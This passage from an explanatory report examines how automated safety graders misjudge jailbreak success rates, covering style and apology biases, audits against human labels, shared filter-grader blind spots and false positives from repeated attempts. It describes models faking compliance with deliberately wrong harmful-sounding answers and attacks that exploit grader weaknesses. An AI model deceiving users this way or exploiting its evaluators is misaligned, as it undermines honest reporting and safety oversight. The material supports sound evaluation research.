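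The sample was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another grader had already marked as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which nearly any grader gets right, so the HarmBench classifier's overall error rates would be lower than these. The researchers showed that the same grader makes different errors on different models under the same attack, but they did not test any defences.

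### Apologies and writing style

Many defences change a model's tone, and two experiments isolated the effect of tone on graders. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven language models as safety graders. The researchers collected 4,606 responses from various models to 576 prompts, which specialist annotators had written on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They paired each response with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology for being unable to respond. The grader had to choose the safer of the two or call a tie, and a tie was always the right answer.

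GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. Its net preference was 97, where 0 means no bias and 100 means always choosing the apologetic copy. GPT-4o scored 83, Claude 3 Haiku 67 and Llama 3 70B 66. Command R Plus showed almost no bias, at −2, while the smaller Command R tended to prefer the copy without the apology, at −49.

In a second test, the researchers compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. The apology raised that model's share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, but lowered it by 8 points when Command R was the grader. The effect was smaller than in the first test because the responses also differed in substance.

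These graders chose the safer of two responses rather than deciding whether one attack succeeded, so the percentages cannot be used as error rates in the formula. But they suggest how a defence could lower the TPR. If safety training teaches a model to apologise before complying, a grader with this bias will miss more successes. The graders were also models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may be less easily swayed.

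Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why ordinary validation can miss the problem. Models often apologise when they refuse, so if most safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a grader can agree well with people just by recognising apologies. Its high score will not carry over to a system that apologises and then answers.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured effects that do fit the formula. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses and had a language model rewrite all of them in other styles without changing the content. One style read like a story. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and for the story style agreed with every one. The true rate was therefore 50% before and after. The four graders' results changed as follows, with the measured rates worked out from the published error rates:

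| Grader | TPR, original → story | FPR, original → story | Measured rate, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

A defence that only made the model write in this style would appear to lower the attack success rate by 16 percentage points when graded by the HarmBench classifier. When graded by Llama Guard 3, it would appear to make the model slightly worse. The Llama Guard 3 difference is four verdicts out of 100 and may be chance, but a net change of 16 is harder to dismiss. Rewriting the responses in a less literary style, as formal news reports, also lowered the HarmBench classifier's TPR, from 88% to 76%.

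Eiras and colleagues showed that a change of style is enough to shift a grader's errors. They changed the style directly rather than testing a defence that changes it, so their result doesn't show how much any real defence shifts those errors.

### Answers that only sound harmful

A model can also answer a harmful request with something that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong, such as a recipe that names chemicals that don't exist. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategic dishonesty. A convincing fake is harder to grade than a refusal because it looks like a successful attack to anyone who cannot check the content.

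The researchers tested which models would do this by giving more than 80 of them harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking. The instructions gave balanced arguments for the options and an example of each. Some models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never faked, while others often chose faking over refusing. Even closely related models differed, with Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tending to fake and Grok 3 not. Qwen3-32B faked 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 5% when it did not, but reasoning had no consistent effect across the Qwen3 family. The researchers found no clear cause, and the overall correlation between faking and capability was weak and not statistically significant.

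In a second experiment, the models were told to produce fakes. Responses that still refused were removed, and eight widely used graders scored the rest from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The fakes from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.77 with the original Llama Guard, the lowest of the eight, and more than 0.99 with two others. StrongREJECT, which was designed to distinguish willingness to help from useful help, gave them an average of 0.98 even when it ran on GPT-5-mini. More capable models generally produced more convincing fakes, but GPT-5's answers averaged only 0.15 across the eight graders.

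Llama Guard was the hardest grader to fool. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its known tendency to flag very little, rather than to an understanding of the chemistry. That tendency gives it few false positives but an exceptionally high rate of missed harm.

The effect on a comparison could be large. Suppose two models have the same true rate of 5%, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and marks 95% of fakes and 3% of other failures as successes. If the first model never fakes, its measured rate is about 7%. If a fifth of the second model's failed responses are fakes, the grader's FPR on that model rises to about 21% and the measured rate to about 25%, which would make the second model look more than three times as vulnerable as the first.

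Whether a grader is wrong to count a convincing fake as a successful attack depends on the success criterion. The invented company's criterion requires specific, usable instructions, so a grader that counts a fake is wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human labellers judged whether the model was willing to comply and ignored whether its instructions would work, so a grader that counts a fake is correct by that criterion. Two studies with different criteria could therefore correctly report different false positive rates for the same grader on the same responses.

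The evidence that the fakes were harmless is stronger for some models than for others. For models whose internal workings they could inspect, Panfilov and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise dishonesty. On three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of the responses to ordinary requests. The researchers also tested the probes on mathematics problems with harmful themes, where they could check whether the model had given a deliberately wrong answer. The probes worked well on the larger models and poorly on the small ones. Nobody outside the companies can run such probes on closed models such as Gemini. The main evidence that those models' answers were harmless is that the researchers had told the models to make them harmless, and some of the supposed fakes may have contained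 useful information.

One test of faking as a defence gave Qwen3-32B a standing instruction to answer harmful requests with fakes, which look harmful but are not. The test then ran an automated attack on the model with 50 harmful requests. Refusals disappeared as the attack continued, and the HarmBench classifier scored the outputs as harmful. These results alone would suggest that the attack had broken the model, but a dishonesty probe classified 96% of the outputs scored as harmful as fakes. If the probe was right, the defence was mostly working and the grader's false positive rate was close to 100%, so the measured rate of harmful outputs would have been high whatever the true rate was.

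Panfilov and colleagues advise developers against encouraging this behaviour, because a habit of deceiving users could spread to ordinary requests. They also warn that it may only delay attackers, while giving the provider a false sense of security.

It is less certain how often models fake compliance in ordinary safety tests without being prompted to. The first experiment offered faking as an option, and the second required it. Panfilov and colleagues quote reports from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing in which models appeared to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, and automated graders misgraded the answers. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how common it is.

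### When the filter is also the grader

Suppose a company installs a classifier that blocks any response with a harm score of 0.5 or more. It then tests the system with attacks and uses the same classifier, at the same threshold and on the same text, to grade the responses that reach the user. Those responses have all scored below 0.5, so the grader marks them as harmless. The blocked responses also count as failed attacks, because the attacker received nothing. The measured attack success rate is therefore always zero, even if harmful responses get through.

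The company would measure an attack success rate of 0% however bad the filter is. If 60% of attacks succeed without the filter and the classifier catches 80% of those, 12% still succeed. If it catches only 10%, 54% still succeed. In the formula, the grader's TPR on the defended system is zero, because the only successes left are the ones this classifier cannot recognise.

Of the four graders Eiras and colleagues tested, WildGuard was the most accurate on ordinary responses, but it missed every harmful response under two attacks on the grader. If a company used WildGuard as both the defence and the grader, and an attacker could achieve the same effect on the live system, every attack could succeed while the evaluation recorded no successes.

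The overlap is easy to create by accident. Eiras and colleagues point out that organisations use the same sort of model to screen live conversations and to score safety tests. Developers released Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma to moderate a chatbot's inputs or outputs, and researchers now use all three as graders. A company might well choose the same well-known model for both purposes.

The measured rate is exactly zero only if the grader and the filter use the same classifier and threshold and read the same text. A grader with a lower threshold would flag some of the responses that passed the filter. A grader that also reads the user's request might do the same if the filter reads only the response. A prompted language model may give different verdicts on the same text. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's choices changed between identical runs, even with its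 randomness setting at zero. A measured rate slightly above zero therefore does not prove that the grader is independent of the filter.

A weaker version of the same problem can occur when the filter and grader are different classifiers that make similar mistakes. Suppose again that the filter catches 80% of successful attacks and leaves a true rate of 12%. A grader with a TPR of 80% and independent errors would detect 9.6 of those 12 percentage points. A grader that shares most of the filter's weaknesses might detect only a quarter of what the filter missed, or 3 percentage points. Its TPR in a general validation test could still be 80%, because that test would include the easy cases that the filter had already removed.

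Shared training data is one likely cause of similar mistakes. To test an attack, Huang and colleagues generated many responses to each request, then used one classifier to pick the most harmful response and another to grade it. They trained both classifiers in the same way, on different data from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, using the grader itself to pick the response raised the attack's success rate only modestly, so the two classifiers were nearly interchangeable for this purpose. A filter and a grader trained this way would provide little check on each other.

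Graders from different developers also share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined how each of four graders did on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the graders, with overall accuracy between 51% and 59%, were each right about no more than 30% of these responses. At least three of the four are versions of Meta's Llama models, which may be part of the reason, though some responses are probably hard for any grader. When the same classifier is both filter and grader, it is guaranteed to find no harmful responses among those that pass the filter. Using another company's classifier as the grader removes that guarantee, but people would still need to label a sample of the responses that pass to learn how many harmful ones the new grader misses.

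## How often graders disagree with people

Researchers who compare automated graders with human labels have reported accuracies from about 50% to 97%. A coin toss would get 50% on a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. Some of these figures describe the same grader on different responses, so the variation isn't only between graders.

### From refusal phrases to rubrics

Early jailbreak studies often relied on the keyword rule, which counts useless answers as successes if they contain no refusal phrase. Some researchers used toxicity classifiers instead, but Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be offensive without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can be polite.

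In 2024 Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose grader was meant to stop useless answers from counting as successful attacks. The grader is a language model with a scoring rubric. It gives refusals a score of 0 and rates every other response on how specific and how convincing it is. A formula then combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. An attack therefore scores poorly if it stops a model from refusing but produces only vague answers.

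The rubric tests a response's content instead of searching for refusal phrases. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and StrongREJECT gave very high scores to the deliberately false answers described in the previous section.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

The most pessimistic figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which appeared in March 2026 and then at the machine learning conference ICML. The researchers used five attack methods on four models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They then checked four graders, including the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses.

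Three of the graders were between 51% and 59% accurate. The paper gives the average accuracy of all the graders as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

A badly chosen threshold could make a good grader look bad, so the researchers also calculated the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold and is 0.5 for a grader that guesses at random. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

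The researchers conclude that graders do no better on average than a coin flip when they assess attacks. That claim is broader than their evidence supports, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. In a hypothetical test, 700 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals. A second grader that recognised all the refusals and got 55% of the other 300 right would be 86.5% accurate overall. If people labelled only those 300, the same grader would score 55%, little better than chance.

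This selection also lowers the AUC. If two graders rely on similar cues, keeping only the responses that one scored highly removes many of the easy cases for the other, and those cues are much less helpful for sorting the responses that remain.

The audit also can't be used to estimate how many successes StrongREJECT missed, because the labellers never saw harmful responses that it scored as harmless. The other graders' TPRs apply only to successes that StrongREJECT caught.

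Some of the apparent errors may also arise because the labellers judged willingness to comply. A grader that checks for useful content would mark a compliant but useless answer as a failure, and the audit would count that as an error.

The sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, and the other graders could barely distinguish the correct flags from the false ones. They therefore offer little help as a second opinion on StrongREJECT's flags. The researchers calculate that correcting for false positives greatly reduces the measured success of several attacks, particularly one that makes many attempts at each request.

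They also found that people did not rate responses from later stages of an attack's search as more harmful than earlier ones. They suggest that some attack programs may be finding weaknesses in the grader or merely suppressing refusals. They acknowledge that their selection of responses also contributes to this result, because it removed most of the refusals before the comparison.

### Errors in both directions

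Other audits help show which kind of mistake graders make. A June 2026 audit used 596 responses from the HarmBench classifier's validation set and treated the majority vote of human labellers as correct. A trained classifier had a TPR of 97% and a precision of 84%. Three prompted language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but TPRs between 6% and 65%.

A grader's count of successes equals the true number times its TPR, divided by its precision. The classifier would therefore overcount successes by about 17% on that sample. The prompted model with the lowest TPR would report less than a tenth of the true number, and the one with the highest would report at most about 80% of it. A developer could make the same defence look weak or strong by choosing between these graders.

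The grader that Timm and colleagues built for the FAR.AI leaderboard also erred mainly by missing successful attacks. On 600 human-labelled responses, its FPR was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model. But it missed 33% of successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity, where its miss rate was lowest. If a model were equally vulnerable in both subjects and false positives were negligible, its measured attack success rate would be about a quarter lower in biology than in cybersecurity. The researchers balanced the sample by subject and verdict, so these error rates may not match those on the full set of responses.

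*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found the opposite error in a study of agents that store memories between tasks. A person checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses. On one of three measures, the grader flagged all 81 cases that the person had marked, but also 80 of the 774 that the person had not. Its false positive rate was only 10%, yet the measured rate was 19%, about double the true rate of 9.5%. On the other two measures, the grader's precision was 69% and 61%, and it again missed very few cases.

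A grader can have high overall accuracy and still miss most unsafe responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automated graders on 35,508 responses to Chinese questions that researchers had disguised in 21 ways. Language models helped produce the reference labels, and three experts audited samples of them. One grader, NeMo Guard, was 81% accurate but caught only 26% of the unsafe responses. Its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the responses were unsafe, so a program that called every response safe would have been about 80% accurate.

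YuFeng-XGuard had the highest TPR of the seven, 64%, and an FPR of 12%. With a fifth of the responses unsafe, it would mark about 23% as unsafe. It would miss more than a third of the unsafe responses, but its false alarms happen to offset them, so the total is close to the true share.

All seven graders did much worse on the two disguises that produced the highest rates of unsafe responses. The best true positive rate was 14% for one disguise and 26% for the other. Someone using any of these graders could conclude that the two most effective attacks hardly worked.

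### Changing the grader and nothing else

Even without human labels, researchers can learn how much a result depends on the grader by running several graders on the same responses. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this with Garak, an open-source program that sends many attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. Most of Garak's built-in graders are simple rules. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and graded each of the roughly 23,000 responses with both the built-in grader and Grok-4.1.

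The two graders, a rule and a language model, disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, including one where they disagreed on 97%. Noise can't explain a rate that high, since grading by coin toss would produce disagreement only half the time. The two graders must have been applying almost opposite criteria in that category.

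Erez and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 to judge the responses in the 22 unstable categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with the built-in graders 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time. They describe this as an improvement in accuracy from 72% to 89%, but both figures measure agreement with another language model. The only human labels come from the study's first author, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted a success and the author counted a failure.

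In four categories, Garak's built-in grader did better than the language model Grok-4.1, agreeing with GPT-5.2 more often. In one of these, it agreed on 88% of responses, compared with 79% for Grok-4.1. Garak's rules check for a specific outcome in each category, whereas Grok-4.1 had one general instruction for every category. The researchers suggest writing a separate instruction for each kind of attack.

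They also warn that measured attack success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. They calculated these ranges from the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. Two graders' rates can differ by at most that share, and they differ by less whenever disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

A change of grader can also reverse the ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored seven attack methods on three models with a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a prompted Qwen3 model. Averaged over the three models, the measured success rates for four of the attacks were:

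| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Prompted Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| PAP | 62% | 7% | 53% |

The trained classifier ranked using languages with little training data as the most effective of the seven attacks, while the prompted model ranked it the least effective. DeepInception never worked according to the classifier, but was among the better attacks according to the prompted model. The keyword rule gave the highest success rate for all four attacks in the table, but neither of the other two graders was consistently stricter than the other. The study has no human labels, so it can't establish which grader was right. The possible causes it lists are different definitions of success, difficulty with stories or foreign languages, and differences in how candidate responses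 were selected.

Small prompted models seem prone to labelling harmful answers as evasive, so they undercount successful attacks, which is the reverse of the keyword rule's error. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared eight graders on the same responses and obtained attack success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. It traces the low rates to models with seven to nine billion parameters that made this mistake. Grading instructions commonly describe an evasive answer as one framed as fiction or padded with disclaimers, but also tell the grader to judge substance over form. The small models tended to respond to the framing.

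### Whether panels of graders help

An obvious remedy for unreliable graders is to use several and take a majority vote. This works well when the graders make independent mistakes. Three such graders, each right 80% of the time, would together be right 89.6% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would be no more accurate than any one of them.

Erez and colleagues took a majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4, which had individually agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89%, 85% and 82% of responses. The majority agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88%, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone. If the graders had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have agreed with GPT-5.2 on about 94%, so they must often have been wrong about the same responses. Two weaker graders can also outvote a better one, even when their mistakes are partly independent.

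Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared its graders' agreement with their accuracy on 100 kinds of harmful request. For several kinds, the graders were almost unanimous yet consistently contradicted the human labels. The average of the graders' scores also had no clear correlation with people's ratings.

Disagreement among a grader's repeated verdicts can still identify responses that a person should read. The grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* judged each response five times. When the five verdicts split, its overall verdict matched the human annotator's on 56% of responses, which was no better than chance given how often each recorded a success. When all five agreed, they matched the annotator's verdict on 79% of a sample of 80. The annotator therefore still rejected about a fifth of the unanimous verdicts. All five verdicts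 came from the same grader, so any fixed bias would have affected them all.

Panels are nonetheless becoming part of standard tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a panel of language models, whose grades the developers compared with human labels for 859 responses. The developers also used these labels to choose the panel and refine the test. A panel that does best on a set of labels does so partly by luck, so that agreement would overstate how well it does on new responses. The labelled set also omits two attacks that the developers later added to the benchmark.

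### Graders that agree well with people

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the highest accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that attacks often surround an answer with irrelevant material, such as a story, and that this misleads graders, including StrongREJECT. JailMeter therefore splits a response into short pieces and extracts those relevant to the original question. It scores the extract for relevance and conciseness and revises it until the combined score stops improving. A language model then decides, from the question and the extract alone, whether the attack produced a complete answer.

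To test this, the researchers wrote 60 malicious questions, combined each with 11 attack methods and sent the results to GPT-4o mini. They discarded responses containing refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the rest. JailMeter was right about 97.3% of them, making nine mistakes. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95% to 99%.

JailMeter achieved this without easy refusals to raise its score, so it is a counterexample to the claim that graders cannot assess attacks. But every response came from one model, and JailMeter's designers also wrote the questions and the labelling rule. That rule required a complete, clear and relevant answer, which is also what they built JailMeter to check for.

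Mu, who designed none of the graders, compared six of them on these 330 responses. Five of the six, including JailMeter and StrongREJECT, need a general language model, and Mu ran them all on the same one, a version of Qwen. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on every measure. StrongREJECT came second, so both beat JailMeter on its own benchmark. The change of language model may explain why JailMeter did worse than its designers reported. If so, the 97.3% describes JailMeter with a particular model, not the method in general.

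The counts below follow from Mu's published scores. People labelled 73 of the responses as successful attacks, so the true rate is 22%. JailbreakBench's grader uses a language model to give a single overall verdict.

| Grader | Accuracy | Successes caught, of 73 | False alarms, of 257 | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 24% |
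| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 26% |
| Marking every response as failed | 77.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All three real graders came within four percentage points of the true success rate, partly because their missed successes offset some of their false alarms. These errors would not balance in the same way against a much stronger defence. If JailbreakBench's false positive rate stayed at about 12%, the success rate it measured would not fall below that, even if almost no attacks succeeded.

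The ranking was similar on a second set of 400 responses, including refusals, from four older models. JADES was 92.3% accurate, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The JADES team created this set, but JADES also scored highest on JailMeter's set, so familiarity with the test can't fully explain its results. Mu suggests that graders do better when they break the decision into parts, although the HarmBench classifier also did well with a single verdict.

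An inexpensive model can also agree well with people. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used GPT-5-Nano to grade two collections of human-labelled responses. The model agreed with 91.9% of the 16,422 labels in the first collection and 93.0% of the 11,708 in the second. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for the first and 0.77 for the second. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement in the first collection and 70% in the second, so the grader did better relative to chance on the first, even though its raw agreement was lower there.

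### Why the figures are so far apart

Several of these tests included the HarmBench classifier, which makes the effect of the sample easier to see. It was 88% accurate on the 400 responses that Mu used. On the 100 responses that Eiras and colleagues later rewrote in other styles, its error rates imply an accuracy of 83% before the rewriting. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on one model's responses to undisguised requests was only 45%, but in that audit StrongREJECT had first removed most of the responses that are easy to grade.

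A sample that includes refusals gives a better estimate of a grader's accuracy over a whole test, while a sample of flagged responses is better for deciding whether to believe the reported successes. It is a mistake to apply an accuracy from one kind of sample to the other, for example by citing 90% agreement on ordinary responses as evidence that nine in ten reported jailbreaks are real.

Researchers can also raise a grader's accuracy by changing the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a benchmark of the 41 kinds of request that graders handled most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. Because these requests were chosen for their high accuracy, some of the improvement is luck that may not recur, although they were easier to grade across several models and attacks. Such a test could also leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

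The criterion matters most for partial answers. Mu counted them as successes in the set of 400 responses, but JailMeter's benchmark counted only complete answers. A grader that applied one rule perfectly would make mistakes under the other. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled willingness to comply, which doesn't exactly match either rule.

People applying the same rule can also disagree with one another. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, sorted responses into categories that included partial compliance and indirect refusal. Its researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, and compared labels at two boundaries between success and failure, called hard and soft. At the hard boundary, kappa was 0.61 between the grader and human labels and 0.56 between two people. At the soft boundary, the figures were 0.57 and 0.69. The human comparison used only 50 responses, so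 the grader's small lead at the hard boundary doesn't mean that it was better than a person. But if two careful readers disagree this often, some of a grader's apparent errors will depend on whose label is used as the reference.

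## How repeated attempts accumulate grader errors

Real attackers can try again when an attack fails, so many evaluations allow several attempts at each goal and count the goal as achieved if the grader marks any attempt as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the resulting "attack success rate" is a share of goals, not of attacks. Each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed, but it also raises the chance of a false positive, where the grader marks a failed attempt as successful.

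### The chance of a false success

Suppose that all K attempts at a goal truly fail. The grader correctly marks any one of them as a failure with probability 1 − FPR. If its errors on different attempts are independent, it gets all K right with probability (1 − FPR)^K. The chance that it marks at least one as a success, and so wrongly counts the goal as achieved, is therefore

chance of a false success = 1 − (1 − FPR)^K.

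If a grader has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, the chance of at least one false positive is 39% over 50 failed attempts and 98% over 392. Some attacks make as many as 10,000 attempts. Keeping the chance below 5% over 10,000 failed attempts would require a false positive rate of no more than about 1 in 195,000.

Even good graders can have a false positive rate (FPR) above 1% on difficult material. Mu measured FPRs of 3.9% and 5.8% for JADES, the most accurate of the six graders compared, on two sets of human-labelled responses. At 3.9%, the chance of at least one false success passes 50% after 18 attempts and reaches 86% after 50. But the set that gave 3.9% excluded responses with refusal phrases. A well-defended model mostly produces plain refusals, so the FPR on its responses may be far lower.

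Errors are also rarely independent. If a model returned the same text 50 times and the grader always gave that text the same verdict, the chance of a false success would stay at 1%. Most cases fall between this and full independence, because a grader misreads responses to some requests more often than others. Suppose it never errs on 90% of requests but marks a tenth of the failed responses to the rest as successes. Its average FPR is still 1%, but after 50 attempts at each request it has wrongly counted about 10% of requests as successes, compared with 39% if errors were independent. Further attempts add almost none. Correlated errors therefore produce fewer false successes, but repeating the test won't expose them, because the same requests will cause them again.

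### More attempts also find real successes

A higher success rate from more attempts can be real. If each attempt truly succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one true success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which has the same form. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 392 times has a 98% chance of getting one. The problem comes when researchers compare rates based on different numbers of attempts.

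Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in the study by Huang and colleagues discussed earlier. Huang and colleagues varied the settings that control a model's randomness and reported success on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that refines its input automatically. They concluded that their method was more effective, but it had 392 tries at each request, eight at each of 49 settings, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have graded 392 of the 500 inputs that GCG went through to reach its final one.

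They then collected 49 responses to each request at every setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, and over 49 tries, a small chance per try can make at least one success likely.

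The number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites requests beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% on the model Vicuna when the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception could generate only one. When both could generate up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points for its search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

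Repeating a request can succeed without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling, and measured a success rate of 83%. The requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model and most of the others scored below 60%, though that study used a different grader. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who tests a new attack with many attempts should show that it beats repeating the unmodified request.

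It's unclear how much of the 83% was real, because some of the 160 requests were harmless, as described earlier, and the argument about repetition assumes a perfect grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* partly checks this with 50 unmodified requests to the same model. With one response per request, none of its three graders recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule counted 100% of the requests as successes, a prompted Qwen3 model counted 50%, and Huang and colleagues' classifier, which had also produced the 83%, counted 80%. One of the researchers read responses and put the rate at about 42%, which they call an informal, subjective estimate. The requests and settings differed, so the 42% can't be used to correct the 83%. But the results suggest that repetition did overcome the model's refusals on many requests, and that the classifier reported nearly twice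 as many successes as a person would have.

### Searching for a high score

Many attack programs generate several responses, score each one with a grader and keep the highest-scoring one. A response can score highly because it is harmful or because the grader overrates it. If harmful responses are rare and overrated ones are common, the response kept will usually be an overrated one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this implicit judge hacking when it results from generating many candidates. It calls the effect explicit when the attack also uses the scores to decide what to try next, because each mistake in the attacker's favour then steers the search towards similar responses. Both kinds can occur even if nobody designed the attack to fool the grader.

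*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how many false successes a grader can count when an attack selects among several responses. One attack translated each request into four languages, and a scoring model picked one of the four responses for the classifier to grade. On Vicuna, the classifier counted 40 of 50 requests as successes. When the researchers read the 50 selected responses, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. At most 19 could have been real answers, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were false.

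A search can also succeed more often without making any single answer more harmful. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tracked StrongREJECT's scores throughout five attacks. The responses roughly formed three groups: refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As GCG's search went on, the models refused less often, but on three of the four models the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed. For example, if a search raises the share of non-refusals from 10% to 40%, and half of them are harmful throughout, the attack succeeds four times as often.

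This fits the suggestion in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that some attacks merely suppress refusals. Beyer and colleagues expected a version of GCG guided by a grader's verdicts to search for more harmful content, but they saw much the same pattern and could not explain why.

### Best-of-N and the correction for precision

An attack called best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at each request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest measured success rate of any attack tested. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision against human labels, and best-of-N's rate became the lowest. A single positive verdict was poor evidence that best-of-N had broken the model, so the researchers advise testers to collect several positive verdicts for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

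Beyer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated sampling. Two people labelled 400 responses that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. StrongREJECT's precision was 59% when the attack had produced only one response. It was 54% in runs where just one of many responses was marked as harmful, which are the runs most likely to be counted as successes by mistake. The researchers then estimated the chance that at least one positive verdict in each run was correct, and used this to adjust the success rates. For the AutoDAN attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment lowered the success rate from 71% to 57% with one attempt, but only from 96% to 95% with 50 attempts.

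The correction for single attempts looks too small. The stated precision of 59% would reduce 71% to 42%, but the published figure implies a precision of about 80%. Using 59% would strengthen the researchers' conclusion that removing false positives often lowers single-attempt results more than repeated-attempt results.

The two papers differ mainly in how many positive verdicts each goal received. If the grader's precision is 54% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one positive verdict is correct is 54% with one verdict, 79% with two and 96% with four. Most of Beyer and colleagues' successful runs had several positive verdicts, so false positives rarely changed the result. Multiplying by precision assumes one positive verdict per goal, which is reasonable when the test stops at the first one.

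The corrected success rate can depend heavily on the method of correction. Suppose an attack has a measured success rate of 90% and the grader's precision is 30%. Multiplying the two gives a corrected rate of 27%. But if every goal counted as achieved had five independent positive verdicts, and only one of them had to be correct, the corrected rate would be about 75%.

Precision also seems to have been lower in the Coin Flip audit. Its published counts show 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses among those StrongREJECT had flagged, a precision of 22%. The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, but the paper also reports that higher harm ratings were less common, which fits the counts. At 22%, testers would need 13 independent positive verdicts to be 95% sure of at least one real success. An attack that gets a few scattered positives in thousands of attempts is therefore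 much more exposed to grader error than one that gets harmful answers in many of its 50 attempts.

Requiring several positive verdicts helps only if they could be wrong for different reasons. Grading the same response again removes only the grader's random errors. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, required ten positive verdicts out of ten for each attack prompt instead of one out of one. Measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the rate for an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. When the grader's randomness was set to zero, the stricter rule changed nothing, because the grader gave the same verdict every time, even when it was wrong.

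Monteuuis and colleagues treat the lower rates as more accurate, but requiring a unanimous vote also rejects real successes. If a grader correctly flags a harmful response 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will flag that response ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Some of the drop in rates may therefore come from missed successes.

### When an effective defence looks broken

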